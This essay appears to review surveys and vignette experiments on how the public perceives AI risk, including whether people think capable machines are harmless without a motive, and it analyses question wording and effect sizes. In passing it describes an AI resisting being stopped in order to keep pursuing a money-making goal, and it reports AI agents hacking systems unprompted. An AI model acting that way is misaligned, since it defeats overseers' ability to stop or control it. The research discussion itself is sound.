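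These results fit the belief but are weak evidence for it. An AI that acts on its own "to harm people" sounds like one that intends to hurt them, and a person who uses AI to harm others certainly intends to. Respondent B, who worries only about accidents, has no obvious way to say so, though B might read "to harm people" loosely and agree with the first statement. The comparison therefore shows that people worry more about malicious users than about machines acting alone, but it doesn't measure what they expect from a machine with no special motive.

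The attacker's malice was also part of the question in a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that nearly nine in ten adults thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems". Before the summer, most people would probably have taken that phrase to mean a criminal using AI, but it now describes what OpenAI's agents did without a criminal directing them.

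Questions about unintended harm are rarer. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* reported that 69.5% of adults thought using AI in science and technology would "have unintended outcomes that are harmful". This is good evidence that people accept the idea of unintended harm. But the question doesn't specify how serious the harm must be, so someone thinking of a spoiled experiment could agree and still believe that capable machines would need a special motive to be dangerous.

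The question closest to the belief is an old one from elsewhere in the same survey. GovAI described several "governance challenges" and asked how likely each was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years. In one, "AI systems, while performing jobs they are programmed to do, could unintentionally make decisions" against their users' values, "such as physically harming people". Here a machine causes harm while doing its job, with no wish to hurt anyone.

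In the formula for splitting a risk estimate, that event corresponds to the second product:

P(no motive) × P(harm given no motive)

A and C would answer 0%, because they put the last factor at zero, and B would answer 5%, so the question would sort all three correctly. P(no motive) is at most 1, so the product is at most P(harm given no motive). An answer of 60% therefore implies that the person puts P(harm given no motive) at 60% or more. A low answer is less informative, because it could come from someone who holds the belief, trusts human control, or thinks nearly all advanced machines will have motives.

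Respondents saw a random selection of the challenges, which makes the results roughly comparable:

| What GovAI described | People asked | Chance of 60% or more | Chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI for cyber attacks | 745 | 56% | 3% |
| Unsafe driverless vehicles | 796 | 52% | 4% |
| AI unintentionally acting against its users' values | 783 | 46% | 4% |
| Failures or accidents in critical AI systems | 778 | 37% | 7% |

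Taken literally, these answers mean that hardly anybody held the strict belief in 2018. About 83% put the chance of unintentional harm at 5% or more, and most of the others said they didn't know. People also thought unsafe driverless cars were almost as likely as cyber attacks to affect large numbers of people, even though people don't think cars want to hurt anyone.

There are several reasons not to take the answers so literally. Physical harm was only GovAI's example, and a machine can also go against its users' values by making an unfair loan decision. GovAI described how the harm could happen before asking how likely it was. Someone who had never considered it may have found the description plausible, so their answer doesn't show what they believed beforehand. A fifth of respondents chose the middle band, 40% to 60%, which people often use when they have no idea. The likelihood that "this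 AI governance challenge will impact large numbers of people" is also confusing to estimate, and some respondents may have rated how much trouble the issue would cause for politicians and companies.

The item on critical systems was confusing. Its description mentioned accidents that could kill a tenth of humanity, and 37% of respondents put the chance at 60% or more. It's hard to believe that over a third of Americans in 2018 expected deaths on that scale within ten years. They were more likely thinking of power grid or hospital failures in general.

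### A description that includes the argument

None of these questions explains why a machine with a harmless goal might resist being stopped, but a study described in Travis M.'s *Study Report* does. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

The highest ratings went to misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which all involve people using AI to deceive or control others. Humans ceding control to AI came seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. The order could be further evidence that people worry mainly about malicious users, but it could equally be because scams and fake videos are already common and superintelligence is not. Many neighbouring items also have overlapping margins of error.

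People who worried about one item tended to worry about the rest. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, where 1 means the answers rise and fall in perfect step, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A rating for superintelligence therefore partly reflects how worried a person is about AI in general.

Clearer Thinking randomly divided its participants into two groups. One group of 200 saw only a short definition of each concern. The definition of superintelligence described an AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". The other 203 also read a longer description, which presented instrumental convergence in everyday language. It asked them to suppose that an inventor told a superintelligence to make as much money as possible. The machine might have to take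 over all the resources on the planet, and it would try to prevent anyone from stopping it "because if it gets stopped, it makes less money".

If many people assume that machines need a special motive to cause harm, and this argument persuades them otherwise, the longer description should make them more concerned about superintelligence. The longer descriptions raised the average rating across all 16 concerns by 0.14 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, but Travis M. gives only this combined result. A full-point increase in concern about superintelligence would have added only 1/16, or about 0.06, to the average.

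The separate result for superintelligence would be useful but hard to interpret. The longer description also raised the possibility of a billion superintelligent copies, one person using them to control the world, and the end of all life on earth. Any of these could frighten a reader who ignored the argument about money. An unusually high share of participants, 74%, also claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, so some may have already heard the argument.

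### What people think is inside the machine

Another approach is to ask what people think an AI system is doing. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the data. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the answers. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reports what people thought happens when a chatbot such as ChatGPT responds to a prompt:

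- 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% said that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, which is the correct answer.
- 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said that a human in the background writes each answer.

The first and third answers could easily support the harmless-by-default belief. Databases and scripts contain what people put into them. Neither has a goal or chooses steps towards one, so people could not be in its way. Someone who pictures AI like this can attribute a harmful answer to a mistake in the entries or a malicious author. They have no reason to expect anything like Omohundro's chess robot.

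People's ideas about training are also consistent with this. A third of respondents thought that AI learns to write because "programmers wrote down rules for how to write". The person who told Rethink Priorities that AI "will only do as programed" may have had a similar idea.

This is only a possible explanation, because the poll did not test whether people who picture a database also think AI is harmless. They could worry about what chatbots do to schools or jobs, or think that today's chatbots look things up but future machines will resemble Skynet. The correct answer isn't obviously more alarming, since someone who knows that a chatbot predicts words may see it as harmless autocomplete. Regular users were no better informed, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% the database. Researchers could use the public data to compare the worries of people who chose each answer, but the comparison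 would not show what those people expect from a more capable machine.

In September 2025 the polling company Verasight asked about motives more directly, asking people whether their main AI assistant "has intentions". *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 37% said it probably or definitely does, 47% said it does not and 16% were unsure. The sample was only 353 people, and the margin of error was nearly seven points. Intentions also differ from a special motive, because an assistant could intend to be helpful. Still, a follow-up asking the 47% whether a far more capable assistant without intentions could seriously harm people would come very close to measuring the belief.

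The 2023 AIMS supplement included questions about specific motives. Pauketat and colleagues had respondents rate how far language models, the systems behind chatbots, have 14 capacities, including "seeking power", "having their own motivations" and "deciding their own goals". Ratings of these three tended to rise and fall together, and the researchers called the group self-direction. They also averaged all 14 ratings into an index of how much mind people see in the models. People with higher scores tended to see less risk from AI.

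This result is the opposite of what we might expect if people fear only machines with minds of their own. But the index also included being friendly with humans and upholding human values, and people who think a chatbot has those qualities have good reason not to worry about it. Correlating just the three self-direction items with perceived threat would be more informative. It could show whether people who see motives in machines are more worried, but not what they would expect if the machines had none.

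Support for bans is just as hard to interpret. Anthis and colleagues found that 69% of Americans in 2023 supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans. Some people may have thought sentient AI would be more dangerous than AI smarter than humans. Others may have wanted to spare sentient AI from suffering, since 38% supported legal rights for it.

The main items differ in what they measure and in what an answer could reveal:

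| Measures | Item | Source | Could an answer reveal the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall worry | AIs "may be harmful to future generations" | Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | No. People can agree whether or not they hold it |
| Overall worry | Concern about a threat to human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | No. Concern may or may not depend on a motive |
| Likelihood | AI is likely to cause extinction | Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | No. Agreement is compatible with holding it |
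| Likelihood | "Intended or unintended consequences" of AI | GovAI, June 2018 | No. The wording combines both kinds of harm |
| Likelihood | Risk of AI destroying humanity | The Blaze, September 2026 | No. The scale is too coarse near zero |
| Cause | AI acting alone to harm people, or people using it to harm others | CBS News, September 2026 | Hardly. Both suggest an intention to harm |
| Cause | Harmful "unintended outcomes" | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | Partly. The harm may be minor |
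| Cause | AI harming people unintentionally while doing its job | GovAI, June 2018 | Partly. A high answer counts against it, but a low one has several explanations |
| Cause | Superintelligence, with or without the argument about goals | Travis M., October 2025 | Possibly, with separate results for this item |
| Motive | Whether an AI assistant has intentions | Verasight, September 2025 | Not without a follow-up question about harm |
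| Motive | Whether language models seek power or have their own motivations | Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | No. It concerns whether motives exist, not what happens without them |
| Motive (indirectly) | How a chatbot produces its answers | Mishra, August 2025 data | No. It suggests a reason for holding the belief |

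## Experiments that change how the machine's mind is described

In the AIMS survey, people who saw more mind in language models tended to see less risk in AI. This correlation can't show whether one view causes the other. Researchers can test that with a vignette experiment, in which they write several versions of a short description, give each version to a random group, and ask all the groups the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference.

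To test whether people think capable machines would be harmless without a special motive, the ideal vignette experiment would describe the same capable machine to two groups but mention a special motive to only one. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Psychologists have instead varied whether a machine can act for itself, whether it can feel, and how intelligent it is.

### Acting and feeling

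Psychologists who study how people perceive minds often distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to sense and feel. In 2012 Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued that experience is what makes a machine unsettling. People in their research found a computer more unnerving when it was described as able to feel than when it was described as able to plan and act.

However, people might find a computer that felt hungry unnerving without expecting it to hurt them. Research on threat has focused more on agency. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2017 experiment by Jakub Złotowski and colleagues. In that experiment, people who read that a robot was autonomous saw more threat to human safety, resources and identity, and were more willing to halt robotics research.

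Most people seem to assume that today's AI feels almost nothing. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated the minds of 26 entities, including AI systems. According to the Sentience Institute, participants rated ChatGPT about as able to feel pleasure and pain as a rock, and rated the agency of AI systems in general between that of inanimate objects and ants. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People can evidently blame a machine for harm without thinking that it feels much.

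### What people read about Corion

Pauketat and her colleagues wanted to find out whether autonomy and sentience provoke different reactions. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI tend to combine the two, as *The Terminator* does with Skynet.

Three pilot studies, with 374 American adults in total, preceded the main experiments. In the first, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience. They connected autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Free will came out as part of both, so the two ideas already overlapped in people's minds. In the third, 150 people tested draft descriptions.

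The main experiments were about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Each description consisted of seven statements and an example in which a cool breeze lowers the temperature of a room.

| | Corion has it | Corion lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently. When the breeze comes, it turns itself on, gives up its goal of doing calculations and reads about wind and heat instead. | It can never turn itself on and does not act independently. It stays off after the breeze until someone turns it on for a new calculation. |
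| Sentience | It has unlimited senses and many moods, from mild irritation to intense excitement. The breeze gives it intense pleasure, and it stays content for a long time. | It has no senses, moods or emotions. It feels nothing when the breeze comes. |

Everyone then read the same story about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

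After that, participants rated Corion's mind on scales from 0 to 100 and answered questions about AI in general. For three of these questions, they rated statements about harm from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", which also appears in the AIMS survey. Each person's score for perceived harm is the average of these three ratings.

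### What changed people's fear of AI

In Experiment 1, Pauketat and colleagues compared an autonomous Corion with one that lacked autonomy, without mentioning feelings. Among the 254 people whose answers they analysed, those who read about the autonomous version scored about half a point higher on perceived harm (d = 0.28).

The number d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers are spread. Here the averages differed by about 0.48 points and the standard deviation was about 1.7 points, so d = 0.48 ÷ 1.7 = 0.28. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had read about the autonomous Corion would give a higher harm score than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

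That is a small effect, even though people understood the description. On average, they rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the other version's at 12 (d = 3.2).

Experiment 2 did the same for sentience with 256 new participants. Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm by d = 0.32, slightly more than describing it as autonomous had. But the description of feelings also raised ratings of Corion's autonomy by about 37 points out of 100, although it didn't mention autonomy. Participants who read that Corion enjoyed the breeze apparently assumed that it could also make its own choices, so either belief could have raised perceived harm.

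The researchers designed Experiment 3 to separate the effects of autonomy and sentience. They randomly assigned 741 people to one of four descriptions of Corion, each stating whether it was autonomous and whether it was sentient. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, but sentience no longer made a detectable difference. In Experiment 4, the researchers repeated the test with 1,451 people and removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, in case the labels had influenced the answers. The result was similar, though weaker.

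Pauketat and colleagues report the last two experiments with a different statistic, F. For two groups of about the same size, d is roughly 2 × √(F ÷ degrees of freedom). For autonomy in experiment 3, this gives 2 × √(10.44 ÷ 737) = 0.24.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | d = 0.28 | Not tested |
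| 2 | 256 | Not tested | d = 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | d of about 0.24 | Not detectable (d of about 0.02 in size) |
| 4 | 1,451 | d of about 0.11 | Not detectable (d of about 0.06 in size) |

Weighted by number of participants, the three autonomy results average about 0.16. The decline from 0.28 to 0.11 may be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. In experiment 4, the autonomy effect was only just statistically significant (p = .043), and the difference between it and the sentience effect may also be due to chance. The evidence that autonomy frightens people more than sentience therefore comes mainly from experiment 3.

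The sentient Corion raised perceived harm in experiment 2 but not in later experiments. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people normally assume a sentient machine is autonomous, and that the effect disappeared once the text told them whether Corion was autonomous. An exploratory analysis of experiment 4 supports this explanation, because people who saw more autonomy in Corion also tended to see more harm in AI. The researchers also note that ChatGPT had come out by the time of experiment 3, so the news may have changed what people thought about machines with feelings.

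The paper's summary reports that sentience changed people's reactions more than autonomy did, with an average d of 0.90 against 0.70. These averages come from a meta-analysis that combines 42 effects, on seven outcomes, from several experiments. The summary could easily mislead a reader interested only in fear, because only six of the 42 effects concern harm. Most of the others concern Corion's mind and how well people think they ought to treat AI.

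Being more afraid did not lead people to want more restrictions. Describing AI as autonomous had no detectable effect on support for bans on advanced AI in any experiment. Describing it as sentient raised that support in experiment 2, lowered it in experiment 3 and left it unchanged in experiment 4.

### The version with neither capacity

The version of Corion with no autonomy and no feelings seems closest, among the machines in these experiments, to one without a special motive. It has no emotions or goals of its own, so it can't hate people or want to rule them. If people believe machines are harmless by default, the group that read about this version should be the least worried.

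Pauketat and colleagues predicted that it would be, but the prediction mostly failed. In experiment 3, this group scored lower than people who read about a Corion with both capacities, but the difference was barely significant (p = .049). It did not score clearly lower than either of the other two groups. In experiment 4, no two groups differed significantly. The paper gives the averages in a figure and supplementary tables, not in the text.

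(The paper also says that 114 people in this group failed an attention check in experiment 4, compared with between 9 and 22 in the others. Losing that many people from one group would make the comparison suspect, but the number is probably a misprint. The experiment's totals add up only if 14 people failed.)

The small differences don't show that people lack the belief. They could hold it and still be nearly as worried about AI after reading about a machine with no motives, because the harm questions were about AI in general, not Corion. Respondent A, who thinks that one machine in ten will have a special motive and that the rest are harmless, would consider this Corion completely safe. A would still put the chance of harm from AI in general at 5%, because A learns nothing from one harmless office assistant about who else is building machines. C would stay at 40% for the same reason. Even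 if everyone in the experiment held the belief, the four groups could have given the same answers, so the average score of the group that read about this version would not measure the belief, whatever that score was.

Asking about Corion itself would remove this problem but leave another. The belief concerns capable machines, but this version of Corion does office work and can't switch itself on. Someone who accepts Omohundro's argument could still see little danger in a program that sits idle until a person needs a calculation, and so give it the same low rating as someone who rejects the argument.

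The autonomous version has the opposite problem, as its description changes several things at once. This Corion acts without supervision, has inner goals and motivations, starts interactions by itself, and can swap one goal for another. A person might worry because nobody is supervising it or because it has desires of its own. Only the second worry fits the idea that danger requires a special motive. In Omohundro's argument, by contrast, a machine becomes dangerous while pursuing the goal that people gave it. None of the four versions describes a machine like that, which works independently but keeps its assigned goal. (An improved set of vignettes would include one.)

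No version openly gives Corion a reason to hurt people. Its wish to read about wind is a motive, but not a sinister one. The story about the unfair boss may have suggested a special motive, resentment, because a reader who believes that Corion has feelings could easily imagine that it resents the blame and the overtime. The same story could also make people feel sorry for it. Pauketat and Anthis explain in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* that people tend to grant moral standing to beings they think can have experiences, and in the Corion experiments sentience generally made people more concerned about how AI is treated. If some readers became more afraid and others more sympathetic, the two reactions could have cancelled out in the harm scores.

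The version that was sentient but not autonomous may have confused people. Pauketat and colleagues concede that it is harder to imagine than the others. Films have plenty of machines that feel and act, and a calculator does neither, but there are few familiar examples of a machine that feels but can't act on its feelings.

The participants were also not a cross-section of the country. They came from Prolific, the website Rethink Priorities used, and on average described themselves as somewhat liberal. Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups fair, but the size of an effect could differ among people who don't take surveys for money.

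The experiments show that consciousness alone adds little to people's fear of AI once they know whether the machine can act for itself. This counts against the idea that most people think feelings are what would make AI dangerous. It also gives some reason to doubt that telling people AI is not conscious would reassure them much.

### Whether people expect smarter machines to be kinder

People could also believe that machines are harmless by default because they assume a very intelligent machine would know right from wrong. Its good judgement would then keep it from doing harm unless it had a special motive. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people expect intelligence to bring better morals. Their supplement describes several UK pilot studies, each of which recruited 400 people through Prolific.

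In Pilot A, one group read that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than any human. The other read that AI will not match human intelligence in the near future and that chatbots are "just repeating words back to us without really understanding". Both groups then rated how moral AI would be in the near future, defined as how far it would support the values and behaviour people agree are important. They also compared its morals with a human's, from −3 (much less moral) to 3 (much more), and rated how dangerous it would be.

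Pilot B used an imaginary system called OmegaAI instead of AI in general. One group read that independent experts had tested it on a disease for which researchers had long failed to develop a vaccine, and that it proposed a promising one within minutes. The other group read that its answers made almost no biological sense.

| Average rating | Pilot A, less intelligent AI | Pilot A, more intelligent AI | Pilot B, less intelligent AI | Pilot B, more intelligent AI |
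|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality (1 to 7) | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 3.65 |
| Morality compared with a human (−3 to 3) | −1.65 | −1.16 | −1.60 | −0.76 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| Danger (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 4.07 |

In both pilots, people expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral, but they rated its morals below a human's even when they thought it would be much more intelligent than a human.

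Pilot C partly tested whether people simply thought better of an impressive machine in every respect. Participants first read about an OmegaAI comparable to ChatGPT, then about a breakthrough that made it either much more intelligent or much more moral. Greater intelligence again raised its expected morality, but greater morality raised its expected intelligence only when people compared OmegaAI with a human, not on the general scale. A general good impression may therefore explain some of the effect of intelligence on expected morality, but probably not all of it.

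Myers and Everett call the pattern "resistance to orthogonality", after Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The label is somewhat too strong, because the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, while the participants were predicting what AI will be like. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect a company that can build a more intelligent system to be better at making it behave. Others may reason more like Pinker, who counts understanding people's intentions as part of intelligence.

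The danger ratings complicate the idea that people find intelligence reassuring. In Pilot A, the people who expected more moral AI also considered it a full point more dangerous (d = 0.70). In Pilot B, the more intelligent system seemed slightly less dangerous, but the evidence was weak. The results probably differ because participants in Pilot A were told that machines would surpass them, while those in Pilot B were told that a machine had come up with a promising vaccine.

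A person who holds the harmless-by-default belief could still have rated the smarter AI in Pilot A as more dangerous. They might think that intelligence makes a hostile machine more effective or gives a criminal a better weapon. In the earlier formula, P(harm given motive) would rise while P(harm given no motive) stayed at zero. Neither description mentioned what the AI wanted, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these probabilities people had in mind.

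The less intelligent AI in Pilot A is still informative because its description left so little room for a motive. People who had just read that it was extremely unintelligent and understood nothing rated its danger at 4.05, almost exactly the middle of the scale. They may have been thinking of bad advice or of people misusing chatbots, and the belief that machines would be harmless without a special motive is about far more capable machines than this one. But few of them can have thought the AI was safe because it had no mind.

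## How question wording changes the answers

In the Corion experiments, researchers changed what people read before they answered. Researchers can also keep the description and change the question. In a split-ballot experiment, they give different wordings of one question to randomly assigned groups. Comparing two separate surveys gives weaker evidence of a wording effect, because the surveys may also differ in who answered, when they answered and which questions came first.

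Nobody seems to have run a split-ballot experiment on the belief that capable machines would be harmless without a special motive. But researchers have varied the wording of related questions about what AI is, how people should treat it and how likely it is to cause extinction.

### What people call the technology

In its 2018 survey, GovAI randomly gave each respondent one of four terms: "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". It then asked, without defining the term, which of ten products used that technology. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that most respondents given "AI" chose social robots (64%), virtual assistants such as Siri (63%), driverless cars (56%), smart speakers (55%) and drones without a human controller (54%). Most did not choose Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix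 and Amazon, although all of these use AI.

According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the term used in the question changed the answers for nine of the ten products, all except social robots. On average, the "automation" group ticked about one more product than the "AI" group, and the "robotics" group ticked about half a product fewer than the "AI" group. Some of the low figures, such as the 68% of the "robotics" group who ticked industrial robots, probably reflect carelessness, because GovAI found that people who seemed inattentive ticked fewer boxes.

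When a pollster asks whether "AI" could hurt people without wanting to, many respondents think of machines that talk or move around. People can imagine a motive in a machine like that more easily than in a list of recommended videos. Yet recommendation software is close to Stuart Russell's example of harm without a motive, in which social media platforms maximised clicks. Some people may reject the idea of such harm partly because they don't think of the likeliest cases as AI.

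That is a guess about how the name might matter. GovAI tested whether the name changed something close to a judgement about danger by randomly assigning people to be asked whether AI, robots, or both "require careful management". Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between the three versions were too small to distinguish from chance. But the test was weak, because agreement was so high that the wording had little room to raise it. People could also agree without having any view about the machines' motives, just as they could agree that a chemical plant requires careful management.

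GovAI's respondents were less supportive of developing "high-level machine intelligence", a term for much more capable machines, than of developing "AI", by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. GovAI asked everyone about both, so this was not a split-ballot experiment. Support for a technology is also only loosely related to fear of it.

### Places, dates and arguments

Other wording changes have had small effects or no detectable effect. GovAI asked random groups whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, giving each group a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years or none at all, and found no detectable difference in the answers. The time frame could still matter for questions about extinction, which people might well think impossible in ten years and likely in a hundred.

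GovAI also asked how likely each of its governance challenges was to affect large numbers of people in the United States, and then around the world. The 2018 item closest to the belief was AI that unintentionally acts against its users' values. Its average answer was 60.4% for the United States and 3.6 points higher for the world. The gap was widest for autonomous weapons, at 7.6 points. A respondent thinking about malicious governments would have reason to rate those weapons as a greater danger abroad.

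The 2023 AIMS supplement tested the effect of presenting one side of an argument. Anthis and colleagues asked about a six-month pause in some AI development in two ways. One question mentioned technology leaders who feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and the other mentioned critics who thought AI research could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Support for a pause was 69.1% with the first wording and 65.9% with the second. The questionnaire included both versions, and people who had just supported a pause may not have wanted to contradict themselves. The gap might have been larger if random groups had each seen only one version.

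### The word "sentient"

Answers differ much more when the question includes the word "sentient", but the evidence comes from two separate surveys. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues asked people about the treatment of "sentient robots/AIs". In the supplement, they asked a new sample about "robots/AIs". The table shows the percentage who agreed in each survey.

| Statement (shortened) | "Robots/AIs" | "Sentient robots/AIs" | Difference in points |
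|---|---|---|---|
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% | 18.9 |
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% | 15.7 |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% | 15.5 |
| They deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 |
| I support welfare standards for them | 42.9% | 57.5% | 14.6 |
| I support granting them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 |
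| I support asking institutions to fund research that protects them | 41.8% | 52.0% | 10.2 |
| They deserve to be in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% | 8.4 |
| I would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment | 29.3% | 35.6% | 6.3 |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 |

The average difference is about 12 points. Only the last one is small enough to be chance.

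The word "sentient" gave respondents information as well as adding a tone of sympathy. Anthis and colleagues defined it for them as able to have positive and negative experiences, "such as happiness and suffering". Someone who thinks torture is wrong because it causes suffering has good reason to answer differently once told that the machine can suffer.

Pauketat and colleagues explain that the framing also changed, from a clearly moral one in the main survey to one about risks and safety in the supplement. In the supplement, people answered the safety questions before the questions about how to treat AI. Someone who has just considered whether AI will cause extinction may feel less concern for its welfare. People in the supplement who saw more risk in AI tended to be less concerned about its treatment, although this is only a correlation.

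Three questions had the same wording in both surveys, yet support for the bans they asked about was 4.5 to 8 points higher in the supplement, which gives an idea of how much the framing could matter. Support for a ban on developing sentience in AI was 61.5% in the main survey and 69.5% in the supplement. Support for banning AI-enhanced humans was 65.8% and 71.1%, and for banning robot-human hybrids 67.8% and 72.3%. Timing and sampling chance may have contributed, but differences of this size could account for a good part of the 12 points.

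All ten statements in the table are about what people may do to machines. The AIMS statements about what machines may do to people, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally", don't include "sentient" in either survey, so the comparison can't show whether "sentient" makes people more afraid. The Corion experiments are better evidence on that.

### Percentages and odds

Changing the form of the answer produced by far the largest shift. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran a tournament on threats to humanity and surveyed 912 members of the public alongside it. All were college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with FRI.

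FRI first asked respondents for percentages. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, it asked them to fill in X in the phrase "1 in X" and gave them ten probabilities for comparison. These included the chances of a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (about 1 in 10 million).

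| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median is the middle answer, with half the respondents above it and half below. The median respondent put extinction by AI at 6,000 times as likely as death by lightning in the first survey, and one-hundredth as likely in the second. No event in the news could explain a change like that, and it's hard to believe that most of these people had a firm estimate in mind either time. They probably had a vague sense that extinction was possible but unlikely, and used the question as a guide to what number an unlikely event should get.

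FRI added examples of rare events and switched from percentages to "1 in X" odds at the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. The examples may have anchored people, meaning that their answers stayed too close to the numbers they were shown. The median answer for AI was only three times rarer than the example about the newborn. The "1 in X" form could have had the same effect without any examples, because people are used to hearing odds for lotteries and percentages for elections. Percentages can anchor people too. Someone who means "almost certainly not" may write 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 100 because that already feels very low. A better experiment would separate the two changes by giving some people rare examples written as percentages and others common examples written as odds. It would also assign people to groups at random, whereas FRI compared two rounds with one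 sample.

Neither form is obviously right. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies such as "5 out of every 100" for probabilities under 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. But it warns against comparing risks in the form "1 in X", since readers may think the bigger number means the bigger risk. Its advice is about presenting numbers, but survey respondents could make the same mistake when giving them, and type a large X to express a large danger.

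Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He added that most research on how to forecast well uses questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%. In the online discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an FRI employee guessed that the format would matter less to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, because they should be more fluent with probabilities. Another participant replied that even a much smaller effect could change their estimates enormously.

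This is a serious problem for measuring the harmless-by-default belief. Suppose a researcher counts anyone who puts P(harm given no motive) below 1% as holding the belief. The same person could answer 2% in one format and "1 in 30 million" in the other, and would be counted only in the second. If estimates about machines without a motive behave like FRI's estimates about extinction, the format alone could make a rare belief look nearly universal. Neither format identifies the strict belief well, because whole percentages force people to round one in a million to zero, and "1 in X" doesn't let them answer zero.

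The ratio between the two risks changed far less than the risks themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. A ratio of medians is only a rough indication of how individuals compare the risks, but it suggests that people may have steadier views about which danger is bigger than about how big either one is. Similarly, comparing people's estimates of harm from machines with and without a special motive may be more reliable than using either estimate alone.

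### Why other surveys give such different numbers

Surveys that ask for a percentage don't agree with one another either. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier work in which it asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median was about 15%, compared with 2% among FRI's graduates. The samples differed, so the wording may not explain the gap. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey was only about 1%, so a journalist could accurately report the same survey as showing either little concern or a great deal.

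A median of 15% is also hard to reconcile with the AIMS supplement, in which 47.9% of people with an opinion agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". If "likely" means more than an even chance, nearly half of them put the risk above 50%, while at least half of Rethink Priorities' respondents put it at about 15% or less. The AIMS statement has no deadline, which accounts for some of the gap. But many people probably also agree with "likely" to show that they are worried, and would give a much lower number if asked for one.

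GovAI asked each respondent how likely five of 15 global risks were to happen in the next ten years. Respondents chose from bands of probability, and the middle band was 40% to 60%. All 15 averages fell between 45% and 69%. Together, they imply that eight of these disasters would happen within the decade. GovAI suggested that people may have spread their answers around the middle option, and cautioned against taking the likelihoods literally. AI's average of 45% was the joint lowest, and that ranking is probably more informative than the percentage itself.

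### Comparisons with other dangers

GovAI's respondents could rate AI without ranking it against war or disease, but the Center for AI Safety's statement puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person who thinks AI is dangerous, but less dangerous than nuclear weapons, may reject the statement because of the comparison. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 study, the reason people gave most often for disagreeing with the statement was that other problems matter more.

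The comparison probably prompted some of those objections, but the study can't show how many, because everyone read the same statement, which listed extinction from AI alongside the other two dangers. Some people would have brought up climate change or poverty anyway, because the statement is about priorities. A split-ballot experiment with and without the comparison would measure its effect.

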